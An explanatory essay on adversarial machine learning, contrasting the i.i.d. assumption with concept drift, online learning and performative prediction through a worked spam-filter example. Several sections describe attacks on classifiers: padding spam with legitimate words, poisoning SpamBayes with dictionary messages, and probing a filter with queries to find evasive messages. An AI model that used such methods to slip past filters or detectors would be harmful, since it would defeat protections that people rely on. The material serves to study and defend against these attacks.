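# Why adversarial learning breaks the i.i.d. assumption, and how it differs from concept drift and online learning

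## What the i.i.d. assumption promises and how it can fail

A classifier is a program that assigns labels to inputs, such as "spam" or "legitimate" for an email, or "malicious" or "harmless" for a file. Developers fit it to a training set of labelled examples, measure its error rate on a separate test set, and deploy it on inputs that nobody has labelled. They use the measured error rate to predict how well the classifier will do in use. The standard theory behind that prediction assumes that the examples are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.).

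Adversarial machine learning is the study of classifiers that someone is trying to defeat. The defender trains and deploys the model, and the attacker chooses inputs to make it fail. For example, a spammer may watch which of his messages arrive and rewrite the rest. His next message then depends on the filter, so the filter's error rate on last month's mail may not predict its error rate on next month's. Researchers describe this failure in different ways. Some hold that data that change in response to a model need their own theory. Others treat an attack as one more case of a world that changes over time. A third group holds that the theory of online learning already covers the case, because it assumes nothing about the source of the data. The disagreement depends on a few definitions, which a spam filter can illustrate.

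### Independent, and identically distributed

Each example is a pair (X, Y), where X is the message, represented, for instance, by the words it contains, and Y is its correct label.

"Identically distributed" means that every pair comes from the same joint distribution P(X, Y). If a message has a 40% chance of being spam, and a spam message has a 20% chance of containing the word "invoice", those probabilities are the same for the training messages, the test messages and next year's messages.

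"Independent" means that seeing some messages gives no information about the others beyond what P already gives. A bulk mailing breaks this condition because one copy in the inbox makes a second copy within the hour far more likely.

Independence and identical distribution can each hold without the other. If bulk mailings go out at a steady rate all year, messages have the same distribution at every moment, but neighbouring messages are strongly dependent. If unrelated messages arrive while the share of spam climbs from 40% to 60%, they are independent but not identically distributed.

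### What the assumption buys

Suppose the filter makes 300 mistakes on 10,000 test messages, a measured error rate of 3%. Write ê for this measured rate and e for the true one, the probability that the filter errs on a fresh message from P. Score each test message 1 if the filter gets it wrong and 0 if it gets it right. Under the i.i.d. assumption these scores are independent draws with the same mean e, and Hoeffding's inequality limits how far their average can stray from that mean. For n test messages and any margin t,

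P(|ê − e| ≥ t) ≤ 2 · exp(−2nt²).

Setting the right-hand side to 0.05 and solving for t gives t = √(ln 40 / 2n). With n = 10,000, this comes to 0.0136. We can therefore say with 95% confidence that the filter's true error rate is within about 1.4 percentage points of the measured rate, or between 1.6% and 4.4%.

The formula contains no term for the size of the vocabulary, the type of classifier or the shape of P. A neural network with a billion parameters gets the same margin as a list of ten forbidden words. More data narrow the margin only slowly: halving it takes four times as many messages, and a margin of one point takes about 18,400. (The lower figure of about 15,000, which 1cademy's *Sample Complexity for Error Estimation* gives for a margin of ±1 point, corresponds to the one-sided form of the inequality, without the factor 2.)

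Practitioners mostly rely on test sets because it is impractical to prove in advance that a deep neural network which fits its training data will also do well on new data. *Generalization in Classification*, a chapter of the textbook Dive into Deep Learning, says such a proof would require perhaps trillions of examples.

Identical distribution makes the average test score an estimate of the filter's error on future mail, and independence lets the chance deviations cancel. Suppose the 10,000 test messages were 100 unrelated bulk mailings of 100 identical copies each. The filter would classify all the copies in a mailing the same way, so the effective n would be 100, and the margin would widen from 1.4 points to nearly 14.

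### The premise about future inputs

Hoeffding's inequality applies to a filter that is fixed before anyone looks at the test set. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) stresses this condition because developers routinely break it by scoring a filter, adjusting it and scoring it again on the same messages. Hardt and Recht's *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) points out that the resulting filters are no longer independent of the test data, and that the best one's test error understates its true error, sometimes by a lot. Google Research's *The reusable holdout* (2015) describes the same effect on machine-learning competition leaderboards, where a team's public score can keep improving while its model's true performance does not.

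One can partly calculate how much this kind of dependence widens the margin. For 100 filters, all fixed in advance, the inequality holds for all of them at once if the margin grows from 1.4 to about 2.0 points. That calculation does not cover a hundredth filter that its developers designed using the scores of the first ninety-nine, but the inequality does apply to that filter on a test set that nobody has used before.

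A fresh test set is no help when the dependence runs the other way, from the model to the data. The forecast needs a further premise, which can be written as

P(next X, next Y | the deployed filter is f) = P(next X, next Y), for every f.

The mail that arrives after deployment has the same distribution whichever filter the defender chose. Textbooks rarely list this as a separate assumption because it follows from applying the i.i.d. assumption to the whole sequence of messages, including future ones. The filter is a function of the training messages. Future messages are independent of the training messages, so they are also independent of the filter. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) make this premise explicit in *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* when they contrast standard supervised learning with cases where the data-generating distribution is not "fixed and external to the prediction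 problem".

How reasonable it is to assume an unchanging distribution depends on the application. *A Brief Introduction to Causal Inference in Machine Learning* (2024) calls the assumption "pretty strong", since people who have seen a sample often change their behaviour, but also reasonable for the many phenomena in which human behaviour makes little difference over a short horizon. Deploying a galaxy classifier doesn't change the galaxies, but deploying a credit model may change how borrowers behave. Dive into Deep Learning's *Environment and Distribution Shift* gives the hypothetical example of a lender who learns from a model that applicants in Oxford shoes repay their loans more often than applicants in sneakers. Once the lender grants loans on that basis, applicants have a reason to buy Oxfords, even if they mean the lender no harm, and the shoes stop being evidence that an applicant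 will repay.

Choosing between models by their test scores relies on the same premise. If filter A errs on 2% of the test messages and filter B on 3%, the defender will prefer A. But both filters were tested on the same messages, and after deployment each might receive different ones. If A relies on a few words that spammers can easily leave out, while B relies on features that cost them money to change, B could be making fewer errors than A within weeks.

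### Concept drift

Mail changes for many reasons that have nothing to do with the filter. Such change is generally called concept drift, which *Learning under Concept Drift* (Lu, Liu et al., 2020) defines as a change over time in the joint distribution of inputs and labels, P(X, Y). Some authors use "concept drift" only for a change in the relation between inputs and labels, and call the wider category "dataset shift", but Lu and colleagues find the wider use of "concept drift" increasingly common. The wider definition applies whatever the cause of the change.

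The usual types correspond to the factors of the joint distribution. *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (2020) describes three.

In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, P(X), changes while P(Y | X), the chance of each label for a given input, stays the same. *Characterizing Concept Drift* (Webb et al., 2015) gives the example of a business that makes predictions about its customers from socio-economic data while the make-up of its customer base changes. The spam filter would face covariate shift if the company using it opened an office in Madrid and started to receive more mail in Spanish. The correct label for any given message would stay the same, but a filter that saw little Spanish in training might make more mistakes.

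Prior probability shift occurs when the class frequencies P(Y) change but P(X | Y), the distribution of features within each class, stays the same. Suppose "invoice" occurs in 20% of spam and 2% of legitimate mail. When half of all mail is spam, a message with that word has a 91% probability of being spam. When spam falls to 10% of all mail, that probability drops to 53%, even though the word is as common in each class as before.

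Concept shift is a change in the relation between inputs and labels. For example, a user who once wanted a pharmacy's newsletter starts to mark it as spam, so the same text now has a different correct label.

These types rarely occur alone. Bayram, Ahmed and Kassler (2022) observe in *From Concept Drift to Model Degradation* that a change in any one of the component distributions forces a change in at least one other. In the "invoice" example, the fall in the share of spam also changed P(Y | X).

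### Learning in rounds

Online learning theory assumes nothing about how messages and labels arise, not even that they follow a distribution. In each round, the learner receives a message, predicts its label, sees the correct label and the resulting loss, and updates before the next round. The theory bounds the learner's regret, which is its total loss minus that of the best fixed choice. It cannot bound the error rate itself, because the labels might be coin flips.

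Engineers often use "online" more loosely. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Huang, Joseph and colleagues, 2011) applies it to spam filters and intrusion detectors that operators periodically retrain on new data. Such a system may have no regret guarantee.

### Evasion, poisoning and access

An attacker can interfere during training or after it. In evasion, which happens after training, the attacker alters an input so that the deployed model misclassifies it. According to the US standards institute's taxonomy of attacks (NIST, 2025), the altered input typically stays close to the original by some measure of distance. Spammers use evasion when they pad an advertisement with words common in legitimate mail, which Huang and colleagues discuss as the good word attack.

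In a poisoning attack, the attacker inserts or modifies some of the examples the model trains on. Huang and colleagues describe a dictionary attack on SpamBayes, a filter that scores each word by how often it occurs in spam and in legitimate mail. The attacker sends messages that contain an entire dictionary. Once the filter has trained on them as spam, the score of every word in the dictionary rises, and legitimate mail starts to land in the spam folder. They also report poisoning a detector of unusual network traffic. An attacker who added enough traffic during the training period to raise the average load on the network's links by 10% increased the share of later denial-of-service attacks that escaped detection from 3.67% to 28%.

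An attacker's options also depend on what he knows. In a white-box attack he has full knowledge of the system, which for NIST includes the training data, the model's architecture and its hyperparameters (the settings its developers chose for training). Few real attackers know that much, and researchers study this case mainly to test a system against the strongest possible attacker. In a black-box attack he knows little or nothing about how the model works, but he can often submit queries and see the outputs, which may be confidence scores or only labels. In a gray-box attack he has partial knowledge, for example of the architecture but not the parameters.

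Keeping the learning algorithm secret is a weak defence. Huang and colleagues advise designers to assume that the attacker knows it, as cryptographers assume that an opponent knows the encryption algorithm. Even with only black-box access, the attacker's inputs depend on the model, because each reply to a query guides the next attempt. Once a message gets through, the attacker can send it to thousands of other mailboxes.

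The four settings below differ in what the next input can depend on. They also overlap, and the three views differ on how much.

| Setting | What the next input may depend on | In the case of the spam filter |
|---|---|---|
| i.i.d. data | Nothing except one fixed distribution | Next month's mail has the same make-up as the test set, whichever filter is in use |
| Concept drift | The time at which it arrives; the definition leaves the cause of the change open | The share of spam, the language of the mail or the user's preferences change |
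| Online learning | Anything, including all earlier inputs and the learner's earlier choices | Any message may follow any other, and the filter updates after each one |
| A responding attacker | The deployed model and its earlier outputs, as far as the attacker's access reaches | The spammer rewrites the messages that the filter blocked |

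## First view: the data respond to the model

Early spam filters based on naive Bayes, a method that adds up the evidence from each word in a message, worked well until spammers learned to defeat them by inserting words typical of legitimate mail and breaking up suspicious ones with punctuation. When developers adapted the filters to these tricks, the spammers found new ones. In *Adversarial Classification*, Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) argue that learners built for concept drift cannot solve this problem, because they allow the process that generates the data to change over time but do not allow the change to be "a function of the classifier itself".

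The first view distinguishes adversarial learning from concept drift by whether future data depend on the deployed model. If more of next month's mail will be in Spanish whichever filter the defender deploys, he can only try to keep up. But when next month's spam depends on the filter, he can choose the filter partly for the response it will provoke.

### The spammer's cheapest disguise

Dalvi and colleagues model the problem as a game between a defender and an attacker, each with their own costs and utilities. The defender gains from correct labels and loses from mistakes, and measuring a feature may also have a cost. Checking for a word takes almost no resources, but a measurement in counter-terrorism can require many staff. The attacker gains when the classifier accepts a malicious item, but incurs a cost for every feature he changes. He cannot alter legitimate items, and he will not disguise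 a malicious one if the cost exceeds the gain. For example, a spammer will not edit his advertisement so heavily that it no longer sells anything.

Naive Bayes scores a message x by its log odds of being spam:

log [P(spam | x) / P(legitimate | x)] = log [P(spam) / P(legitimate)] + Σᵢ log [P(xᵢ | spam) / P(xᵢ | legitimate)].

Here xᵢ records whether word i occurs in the message. The filter blocks the message if the log odds exceed a threshold, which depends on how much worse it is to lose legitimate mail than to let spam through. In one of the paper's settings, a correct label is worth 1, a missed spam message −1 and a blocked legitimate message −10. Blocking then has the higher expected value only if the odds of spam are above (1 + 10)/(1 + 1), or 5.5 to 1. If a blocked legitimate message counts as −1,000, the odds must exceed about 500 to 1.

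The spammer needs to bring a blocked message's log odds down to the threshold at the lowest cost. Suppose the word "meeting" occurs in 20% of legitimate mail and 2% of spam. Its absence adds ln(0.98/0.80) = 0.2 to a message's log odds and its presence adds ln(0.02/0.20) = −2.3, so inserting it lowers the total by 2.5. A message that exceeds the threshold by 12 needs five such words, and one that exceeds it by 60 needs 24. If each word costs the spammer 1 and a delivered message earns him 20, he will disguise the first message and send the second unchanged. When the changes differ in cost and effect, finding the cheapest combination is a knapsack problem. No known algorithm solves every such problem efficiently, but Dalvi and colleagues approximate the answer by rounding the log odds, which makes the search much faster.

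The defender can run the same calculation backwards. Write A(x) for the message that the spammer sends in place of x. The probability that a spam message arrives in the form x′ is then

P_A(x′ | spam) = Σ P(x | spam), summed over every x with A(x) = x′.

A message just below the old threshold becomes more suspicious under this formula, because many different spam messages would end up there after the spammer disguised them. The adversary-aware classifier replaces the original P(x′ | spam) with P_A and otherwise works like naive Bayes.

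### Results on spam

Dalvi and colleagues tested both classifiers on Ling-Spam, a collection of 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages that the list received. The attacker earned 20 for every spam message that got through. Depending on the scenario, he could add words at a cost of 1 each, add words at 0.1 per character, or replace words with synonyms at 1 each. With the penalty for a blocked legitimate message set at 10, the classifiers missed the following numbers of spam messages:

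| Attack | Missed by naive Bayes (of 481) | Missed by the adversary-aware classifier (of 481) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94 | not reported |
| Adding words | 481 | 93 |
| Adding words, paid by the character | 477 | 94 |
| Replacing words with synonyms | 408 | 164 |

Adding words got every spam message past naive Bayes. Under that attack, the adversary-aware classifier missed about as many spam messages as naive Bayes missed with no attack. The synonym attack did less damage to naive Bayes, but the adversary-aware classifier also undid less of that damage.

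In a small test of ordinary drift in the same paper, Dalvi and colleagues trained both classifiers on Ling-Spam and ran them on another collection, whose legitimate messages concern conferences and jobs. The results were only marginally worse than after training on that collection itself. So a change of population that was not a response to the filter barely hurt its performance, while adding at most twenty words per message let all the spam through. This is good evidence for the first view's distinction, though it comes from a single pair of small collections.

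In the experiment, the attacker followed exactly the strategy that the adversary-aware classifier assumed, so it is less clear how well the classifier would do elsewhere. If a message looks like blatant spam and a spammer could easily have disguised it, the formula gives it no chance of being spam, since a rational spammer would have disguised it. Dalvi and colleagues report that this reasoning let through legitimate messages that naive Bayes had blocked, but it would also let through spam from someone who didn't bother to disguise it.

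### The attacker's move as a function of the filter

The dividing line does not depend on naive Bayes or on a particular list of costs. Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2010), in *The security of machine learning*, state the game in a more general form. The defender chooses a learning algorithm H, and the attacker then chooses a procedure A_E. Nature supplies a training set X from a distribution P_T, and training produces the classifier f = H(X). The classifier then faces data from the distribution

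P_E = A_E(X, f).

The three settings differ in A_E. Under the i.i.d. assumption, A_E returns P_T whatever its arguments are. If the mail changes for reasons unrelated to the filter, A_E still doesn't depend on its arguments, but it returns a different distribution. If an attacker responds to the filter, A_E depends on f, and how much of f he can use depends on his access to it.

Huang and colleagues give the attacker two procedures, one for the training data and one, A_E, for the evaluation data. He chooses both after the defender has chosen H, possibly with knowledge of it. In evasion, the procedure for the training data does nothing. In poisoning, the attacker also influences f, so the model and the attacker's choices depend on each other. Huang and colleagues add that an attacker rarely controls every feature. The sender of an email decides what it contains, but he cannot completely determine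 its route or arrival time, and mail relays add information that he cannot change. If a filter relies on such features, A_E can alter less of the input that the filter uses.

This form of the game involves no assumption about the attacker's rationality, but it also yields no prediction. Determining which filter the defender should choose requires specifying A_E, and most of the work in this tradition consists of specifying it.

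### A filter that retrains into a cycle

Dalvi and colleagues simulated retraining the filter after each attack that adds words, with spammers and filter responding to each other over many rounds. The game never reached an equilibrium, and the defender's utility alternated between two values. When spammers padded their messages with words typical of legitimate mail, the retrained filter stopped counting those words as evidence that a message was legitimate. The spammers then dropped the words, which became rare in spam, so the next filter counted them as evidence of legitimacy again.

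As a simpler example, suppose that a filter scores every message and blocks those at or above a threshold. Legitimate mail scores 0.2 and spam scores 0.8. Spammers can lower a message's score by up to 0.4, but they do so only if it gets the message through, because a disguised advertisement sells less.

The defender starts with a threshold of 0.5, midway between the two classes. Spammers lower their scores to 0.49, and all their messages pass. The defender retrains on the latest round alone, where legitimate mail scored 0.2 and spam 0.49, so the threshold moves to the new midpoint, 0.345. Spammers can't lower their scores below 0.4 to evade it, so they go back to sending their advertisements at 0.8, and the filter blocks all of them. Retraining on this round puts the threshold back at 0.5, and the cycle repeats. Spam gets through every other round for as long as the defender retrains this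 way.

A fixed threshold of 0.35 never fails, because it lies above the score of legitimate mail and below any score that spammers can reach. But a defender using a test set collected before the filter went into use would have no reason to prefer it. In that data, legitimate mail scores 0.2 and spam scores 0.8, so thresholds of 0.345, 0.35 and 0.5 all make no mistakes. A larger test set would not help, since it would contain more messages with the same two scores.

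The cycle depends on the defender forgetting earlier spam. If he instead places the threshold midway between legitimate mail and the lowest-scoring spam he has ever seen, he moves to 0.345 after one bad round and stays there. He no longer mistakes the blocked spam at 0.8 for evidence of what spammers would do against a higher threshold. Remembering everything has a drawback if an attacker can plant messages in the training data, because the planted messages stay there too.

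### Data as a function of the model

Perdomo, Zrnic, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt turned this kind of dependence into a general theory in *Performative Prediction* (2020). A prediction is performative if acting on it changes what it predicts. In one of their examples, a bank predicts that a borrower is likely to default and so charges him a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. Perdomo et al. replace the fixed distribution of standard learning theory with a function D(θ), which gives the distribution of the data when the deployed model has parameters θ. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field that followed, counts adversarial attacks among the problems that fit this description.

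In the filter example, θ is the threshold. If half of all mail is spam, the legitimate half of D(θ) is always at 0.2. The spam is at 0.8 when θ is 0.4 or lower, and just below θ when θ is between 0.4 and 0.8.

The right measure of a model is then its performative risk, the expected loss on the data that the model itself brings about:

PR(θ) = E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θ),

where ℓ is the loss on a single example Z. If the loss counts mistakes, the performative risk is 50% at a threshold of 0.5 and zero at 0.35. An ordinary test set estimates a different quantity, the loss of the new threshold on data from D(θ_old), where θ_old is whatever was in use when the defender collected the test messages.

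Perdomo and colleagues acknowledge that concept drift is more general, since it allows change from any source. Their narrower assumption, that the model determines the distribution, gives them a definite objective to minimise and lets them study where repeated retraining will lead. For this they need the function D to stay fixed, so that deploying the same model at two different times produces the same distribution. A spammer who invents a new trick violates that condition, as does ordinary drift in the legitimate mail.

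### When repeated retraining converges

A model is performatively stable if it has the lowest loss, among all models, on the data that it brings about. Retraining on those data returns the same model. A stable model is therefore a fixed point of the update

θ_{t+1} = the θ that minimises E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θ_t).

Whether retraining reaches such a point depends on how strongly the data react to the model. Perdomo and colleagues call D ε-sensitive if, for any two models θ and θ′,

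W₁(D(θ), D(θ′)) ≤ ε · ‖θ − θ′‖.

W₁ is the Wasserstein-1 (or earth mover's) distance, the minimum average distance that probability mass must move to turn one distribution into the other. A small ε means that similar models produce similar data.

The theorem also places two conditions on the loss. It must be γ-strongly convex, which means that it curves upwards at a rate of at least γ, and β-jointly smooth, which means that its gradient changes at a rate of at most β as the parameters or the data change. If ε < γ/β, retraining converges to a unique stable model. The proof compares retraining from two different starting models. Each round multiplies the distance between them by at most εβ/γ, which is below 1 when ε < γ/β, so the distance shrinks towards zero. Perdomo and colleagues show that all these conditions are needed by constructing cases in which retraining never converges because ε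 is too large, or because the loss lacks strong convexity or smoothness.

The filter example meets every condition except the one on sensitivity. When half of all mail is spam, the threshold θ that minimises the average squared distance to the scores, (score − θ)², is the midpoint between the classes. For this loss β and γ both equal 2, so retraining converges if ε is below 1. But when the threshold rises from 0.40 to 0.41, the spam score falls from 0.8 to 0.40. Half of the mail moves by 0.4, so the earth mover's distance is 0.2 for a change of 0.01 in the threshold, a ratio of 20. Between 0.400 and 0.401 the ratio is 200. No finite ε bounds this ratio, so the theorem does not guarantee that retraining converges.

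The jump occurs because all the spammers have the same limit. If their limits are instead spread evenly between 0 and 0.4, a slightly higher threshold lets in slightly more spam, and the sensitivity is ε = 0.5. Repeated retraining from a threshold of 0.5 gives 0.463, 0.474 and 0.470, and settles at 0.471.

At that threshold, 18% of the spam gets through in every round, while the fixed threshold of 0.35 would stop all of it. Some of this gap arises because the midpoint rule minimises squared distance rather than the number of mistakes. But stability does not guarantee a low performative risk even when training and evaluation use the same loss. No other model does better on the data a stable model produces, but a different model might produce easier data. Perdomo and colleagues prove that the two kinds of solution are close together when ε is small and the loss is well behaved. For larger ε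 they can be far apart. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives an example in which, for ε between γ/2β and γ/β, retraining converges to the model with the highest performative risk.

### Newer results on unstable cases

*Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) drops the earlier requirement that the loss be convex in the model's parameters, which neural networks do not meet, and requires strong convexity in the predictions instead. But it makes a stronger assumption about the data, that a small change in the model's predictions causes only a small change in the distribution. Spammers with a common limit violate this assumption too.

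Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, point out that jumps are common in practice because people act on thresholds. Wisconsin's public schools, for instance, give extra help to pupils whose predicted probability of graduating falls below a cutoff, so a pupil's chance of graduating jumps at that cutoff. With jumps, a single stable model may not exist. They also cite a 2026 proof by Anagnostides and colleagues that, even without jumps, finding a stable model is PPAD-hard once εβ/γ exceeds 1. This means that an efficient method for finding one would also compute Nash equilibria in general games, a problem for which nobody has found an efficient method.

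They avoid both problems by letting the defender choose at random among several models. If he picks uniformly from the models that an online learning algorithm produced over T rounds, the mixture is stable up to an error of Regret(T)/T. This error goes to zero if the algorithm's average regret does. The result requires no assumption about D(θ), so it applies to the filter.

The filter example also shows that this kind of stability can give little protection against an attacker. Retraining on the latest round alone does not have vanishing regret, but retraining on the pooled scores from all past rounds does. Starting from 0.5, the pooled midpoint moves to about 0.42, 0.38, 0.41 and 0.39, and keeps swinging around 0.4 by smaller and smaller amounts. Spam gets through whenever the threshold is above 0.4, which is every other round. The mixture of these thresholds becomes stable in Farina and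 Perdomo's sense, because no fixed threshold has a lower squared loss on the data the mixture generates, with half the spam near 0.4 and half at 0.8. Yet half the spam gets through. The definition compares the mixture with alternatives only on the mixture's own data, and does not account for how spammers would have responded to those alternatives.

### Self-interest without malice

Applicants who buy Oxford shoes to satisfy a lender's model don't intend to harm the lender. Hardt and colleagues study such responses in *Strategic Classification* (2015). A player called Jury publishes a classifier, and a player called Contestant then changes his features, at a cost, to get a better result. Formally, Contestant is in the same position as the spammer. Perdomo and colleagues show that this problem is a special case of performative prediction, where D(θ) is the distribution of people from the original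 population after each has made whatever change maximises his benefit minus his cost.

*The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (2020) has an example similar to the spam filter. A contestant qualifies if his score is at least 50, and a cutoff of 50 would be perfectly accurate if nobody responded to it. When contestants do respond, a cutoff of 52 restores perfect accuracy if, for instance, everyone can raise his score by up to two points, since only those who start at 50 or above can then reach 52. Unlike the senders of legitimate mail, however, some qualified contestants now have to make an effort to obtain what they already deserved. The paper counts this effort as a separate drawback of the classifier.

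Whether the data jump also depends on the form of the reward. Perdomo and colleagues simulate a bank that scores applicants with a logistic regression model. Applicants benefit from every reduction in their predicted risk of default, but face a penalty that grows with the square of the change they make. Their best response is to shift the features they can change from x to x − εθ. Everyone shifts a little, and a small change in the model causes a small change in the data. Spammers in the filter example gain nothing from a lower score unless the message passes, so they either change it enough to pass or leave it alone. The convergence theorem therefore suits graded rewards, such as an interest rate that falls with the predicted risk, better than a filter that blocks a message or lets it through.

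In a leader-follower, or Stackelberg, game, one side commits first and the other responds. In strategic classification the defender leads, and his best choice is the classifier with the lowest performative risk. In the filter example, a threshold of 0.35 is such a choice. A defender who keeps retraining gives up the lead, because he chooses each new classifier in response to the spammers' last move, and they then respond to that classifier.

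Leading well requires a lot of information and computation. In the basic version of Hardt and colleagues' game, Jury knows the cost function, the distribution of contestants and each contestant's correct label. Hardt and colleagues show that, for a natural class of cost functions, Jury can come arbitrarily close to the best achievable accuracy with only a sample of labelled examples. For general costs, *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) describes finding a global optimum as computationally intractable.

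Kantarcioglu, Xi and Clifton reverse the order in *A Game Theoretical Framework for Adversarial Learning*. The attacker first chooses how to transform his items, and the defender then picks the best classifier for the result. The researchers ask whether the arms race can reach a state in which neither side gains by changing its behaviour, and find that the cost of altering items can produce one. In their simulation, items have six numerical features, and the attacker earns 1 for each malicious item that passes unaltered. With equal costs for the two kinds of error, he earned 0.19 per malicious item if he altered nothing. The best linear transformation found by an approximate search raised this to 0.50 when alterations were free, but only to 0.20 when each unit of change reduced his profit by 0.2. A cleverer attacker might do better, but these results suggest that a defender should judge a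 feature by how much it costs the attacker to change, as well as by how well it separates the classes today.

### Opponents who have to guess

In these models, both players know a great deal. Dalvi and colleagues assume that each knows the other's costs and utilities. They concede that this is unlikely in practice, though they think rough guesses are plausible. *Strategic Classification With Externalities* (2024) notes that the standard literature on strategic classification also assumes that the defender knows the cost function. If real attackers know little and act carelessly, their inputs may not depend on the model in any way worth modelling.

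In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek (2005) call it unrealistic to assume that the attacker knows the classifier perfectly, and work out what he can learn by experiment. Their attacker starts with one message that the filter blocks and one that it passes. He can send more messages to a test account behind the filter and see which arrive. He only needs to find a message that passes and stays close to the advertisement he wanted to send, which doesn't require reconstructing the whole filter.

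This is fairly easy for a linear classifier, which compares a weighted sum of the features with a threshold, if the features are continuous. The attacker changes the blocked message one feature at a time until it matches the one that passed. When the filter's decision flips, the feature he just changed must have a nonzero weight. He adjusts that feature to find a message close to the decision boundary, then varies each of the other features until the decision flips again, which reveals their relative weights. Finally, he takes his original advertisement and changes only the feature that offers the most weight per unit of cost. The number of queries is at most polynomial in the number of features and the size of the problem's description.

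The task is harder when the features are words that are either present or absent. Even deciding whether a given word can ever affect the outcome is NP-complete. Lowd and Meek's attacker does not need to know which words can. He starts from the message that passed and reduces the number of differences between it and his advertisement. At each step he undoes one difference or replaces two with a single new one, provided the message still passes. When no such step remains, the message has at most twice the minimum number of differences.

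Lowd and Meek tested the method on two linear filters trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages, with about 290,000 features. An attacker who tried 23,000 dictionary words against the naive Bayes filter needed a median of 23 changes to get through and 261,000 queries to find them. With only the 1,000 most common English words, the medians were 34 changes and 25,000 queries. Against a maximum entropy filter, another linear classifier, the short list gave medians of 12 changes and 10,000 queries. These medians exclude the runs in which the attacker never found a first word that made a difference, which were 16% of those against naive Bayes and 28% of those against the maximum entropy filter.

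Needing tens of thousands of test messages is a serious obstacle for some attackers. Huang and colleagues note that a real attacker also has to send actual emails and may not know how to write one with exactly the features he wants to test. But they add that he can stop as soon as he finds a message that serves his purpose well enough, even if it is not close to the best possible one. Lowd and Meek designed their algorithm to be easy to analyse, and they expect domain knowledge to reduce the number of queries considerably.

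The attacker's messages still depend on the filter through its replies, so his ignorance does not restore the i.i.d. assumption. His ignorance does make D(θ) harder to write down, because the data now depend on how many queries he has made and what he learned from earlier filters. Farina and Perdomo extend their result to data that depend on the whole history of deployed models, but the stability they obtain has the weakness shown in the filter example.

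A more serious problem for the first view is that the defender does not know how far spammers can lower their scores. The threshold of 0.35 is safe because they can lower them by only 0.4. If they could lower them by 0.5, they would reach 0.3 and get through in every round, and a defender who trusted his model would not retrain. A lower threshold would protect him even if spammers could lower their scores further, but with real mail, where legitimate scores vary, it would also block more legitimate messages.

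Some defences depend less than others on attackers behaving rationally. A threshold of 0.35 stops every spammer who can lower his score by at most 0.4, whether he responds sensibly, out of habit or not at all. To set it, the defender needs only an upper limit on how far attackers can lower their scores. Dalvi and colleagues' classifier relies on a prediction of how attackers will respond. Such a prediction can save the defender from blocking legitimate mail unnecessarily, but attackers who behave differently, such as spammers who don't disguise their mail, could defeat the classifier.

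Lowd and Meek leave open how their attacker would fare against a frequently retrained filter. In the filter example, retraining on the latest round only helped the spammers, who always knew the current threshold. But if an attacker needs 10,000 queries to find a way past the filter, the filter may change before he can use what he found.

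## Second view: an attack is a form of concept drift

The second view treats an attack as concept drift, because the wide definition of drift covers every change in the data, including one that an attacker causes. The operator of a spam filter rarely knows why his mail has changed. If the filter misses twice as much spam in March as in February, spammers may have found a weakness in it, or they may have a new product to sell. On this view, he doesn't need to know which, because the remedy is the same. He has to notice the change, collect recent labelled messages and retrain the filter.

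This approach needs much less information than the game-theoretic one. Dalvi and colleagues' classifier requires an estimate of the spammer's costs, and minimising performative risk requires some knowledge of D(θ). A defender who retrains on recent mail needs neither, and can use the same system when the company starts to receive mail in Spanish.

### Windows, detectors and the retraining loop

The simplest method for handling drift is a sliding window. The defender keeps the latest n labelled messages and retrains on them at regular intervals.

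Retraining at fixed intervals wastes effort when the data hasn't changed and responds late when it has changed a lot. Many systems therefore add a drift detector, a separate program that monitors the stream and signals when to retrain. *Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining* (Korycki and Krawczyk, 2020) describes the usual arrangement, which has two levels of alarm. At the first level, a warning, the system starts storing incoming examples and training a new classifier on them in the background. If the change grows large enough to trigger the second level, a drift signal, the new classifier replaces the old one.

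One of the oldest detectors, the Drift Detection Method (DDM), tracks the classifier's error rate. Suppose a filter normally errs on 3% of messages and the detector looks at the latest 1,000. Chance alone makes the measured rate vary with a standard deviation of 0.54 percentage points. A detector might warn at two standard deviations above normal, an error rate of 4.1%, and signal drift at three, a rate of 4.6%. Another popular detector, ADWIN, splits a window into an older and a newer part and signals drift when their averages differ by more than a threshold. It lengthens the window while the data are stable and shortens it when they change.

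Tracking the error rate requires someone to label incoming messages, which is slow and expensive. Detectors that monitor only the inputs need no labels, but they raise many false alarms because most changes in the mail do not affect the filter's accuracy. Margin Density Drift Detection (MD3) is meant to reduce these false alarms by counting only the inputs near the classifier's decision boundary, where its predictions are least certain. A sudden rise in their number suggests that the classifier is about to make more mistakes.

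### What slow drift allows

Learning theory supports the sliding window when the data change slowly. Let Δ be the most that the distribution can change from one message to the next, measured by total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. Let d be the VC dimension of the family of classifiers the defender chooses from. It measures the family's complexity as the largest number of examples that the family can label in every possible way. For linear filters with nine features, d is 10.

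A filter trained on the latest n messages has two sources of error. One is sampling. For a single fixed filter, Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin proportional to 1/√n, and a margin that covers every filter in the family at once is proportional to √(d/n). The other is the age of the messages, because the oldest one in the window comes from a distribution that may differ from today's by up to nΔ. Ignoring constants,

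error ≈ √(d/n) + nΔ.

A longer window reduces the first term and increases the second. They are equal when n = (d/Δ²)^(1/3), where each is (dΔ)^(1/3). The window that minimizes their sum is somewhat shorter, but the resulting error is of the same order. "Error" here means how much worse the filter does on current mail than the best filter in the family.

With d = 10 and Δ = 0.00001, the best window holds about 4,600 messages and the error is about 0.05. At that rate of drift, the share of spam could rise by up to 10 percentage points over 10,000 messages. With Δ = 0.01, the window shrinks to 46 messages and the error grows to about 0.46, so the filter may do little better than guessing. Because the error grows with the cube root of the drift rate, halving the error requires drift eight times slower.

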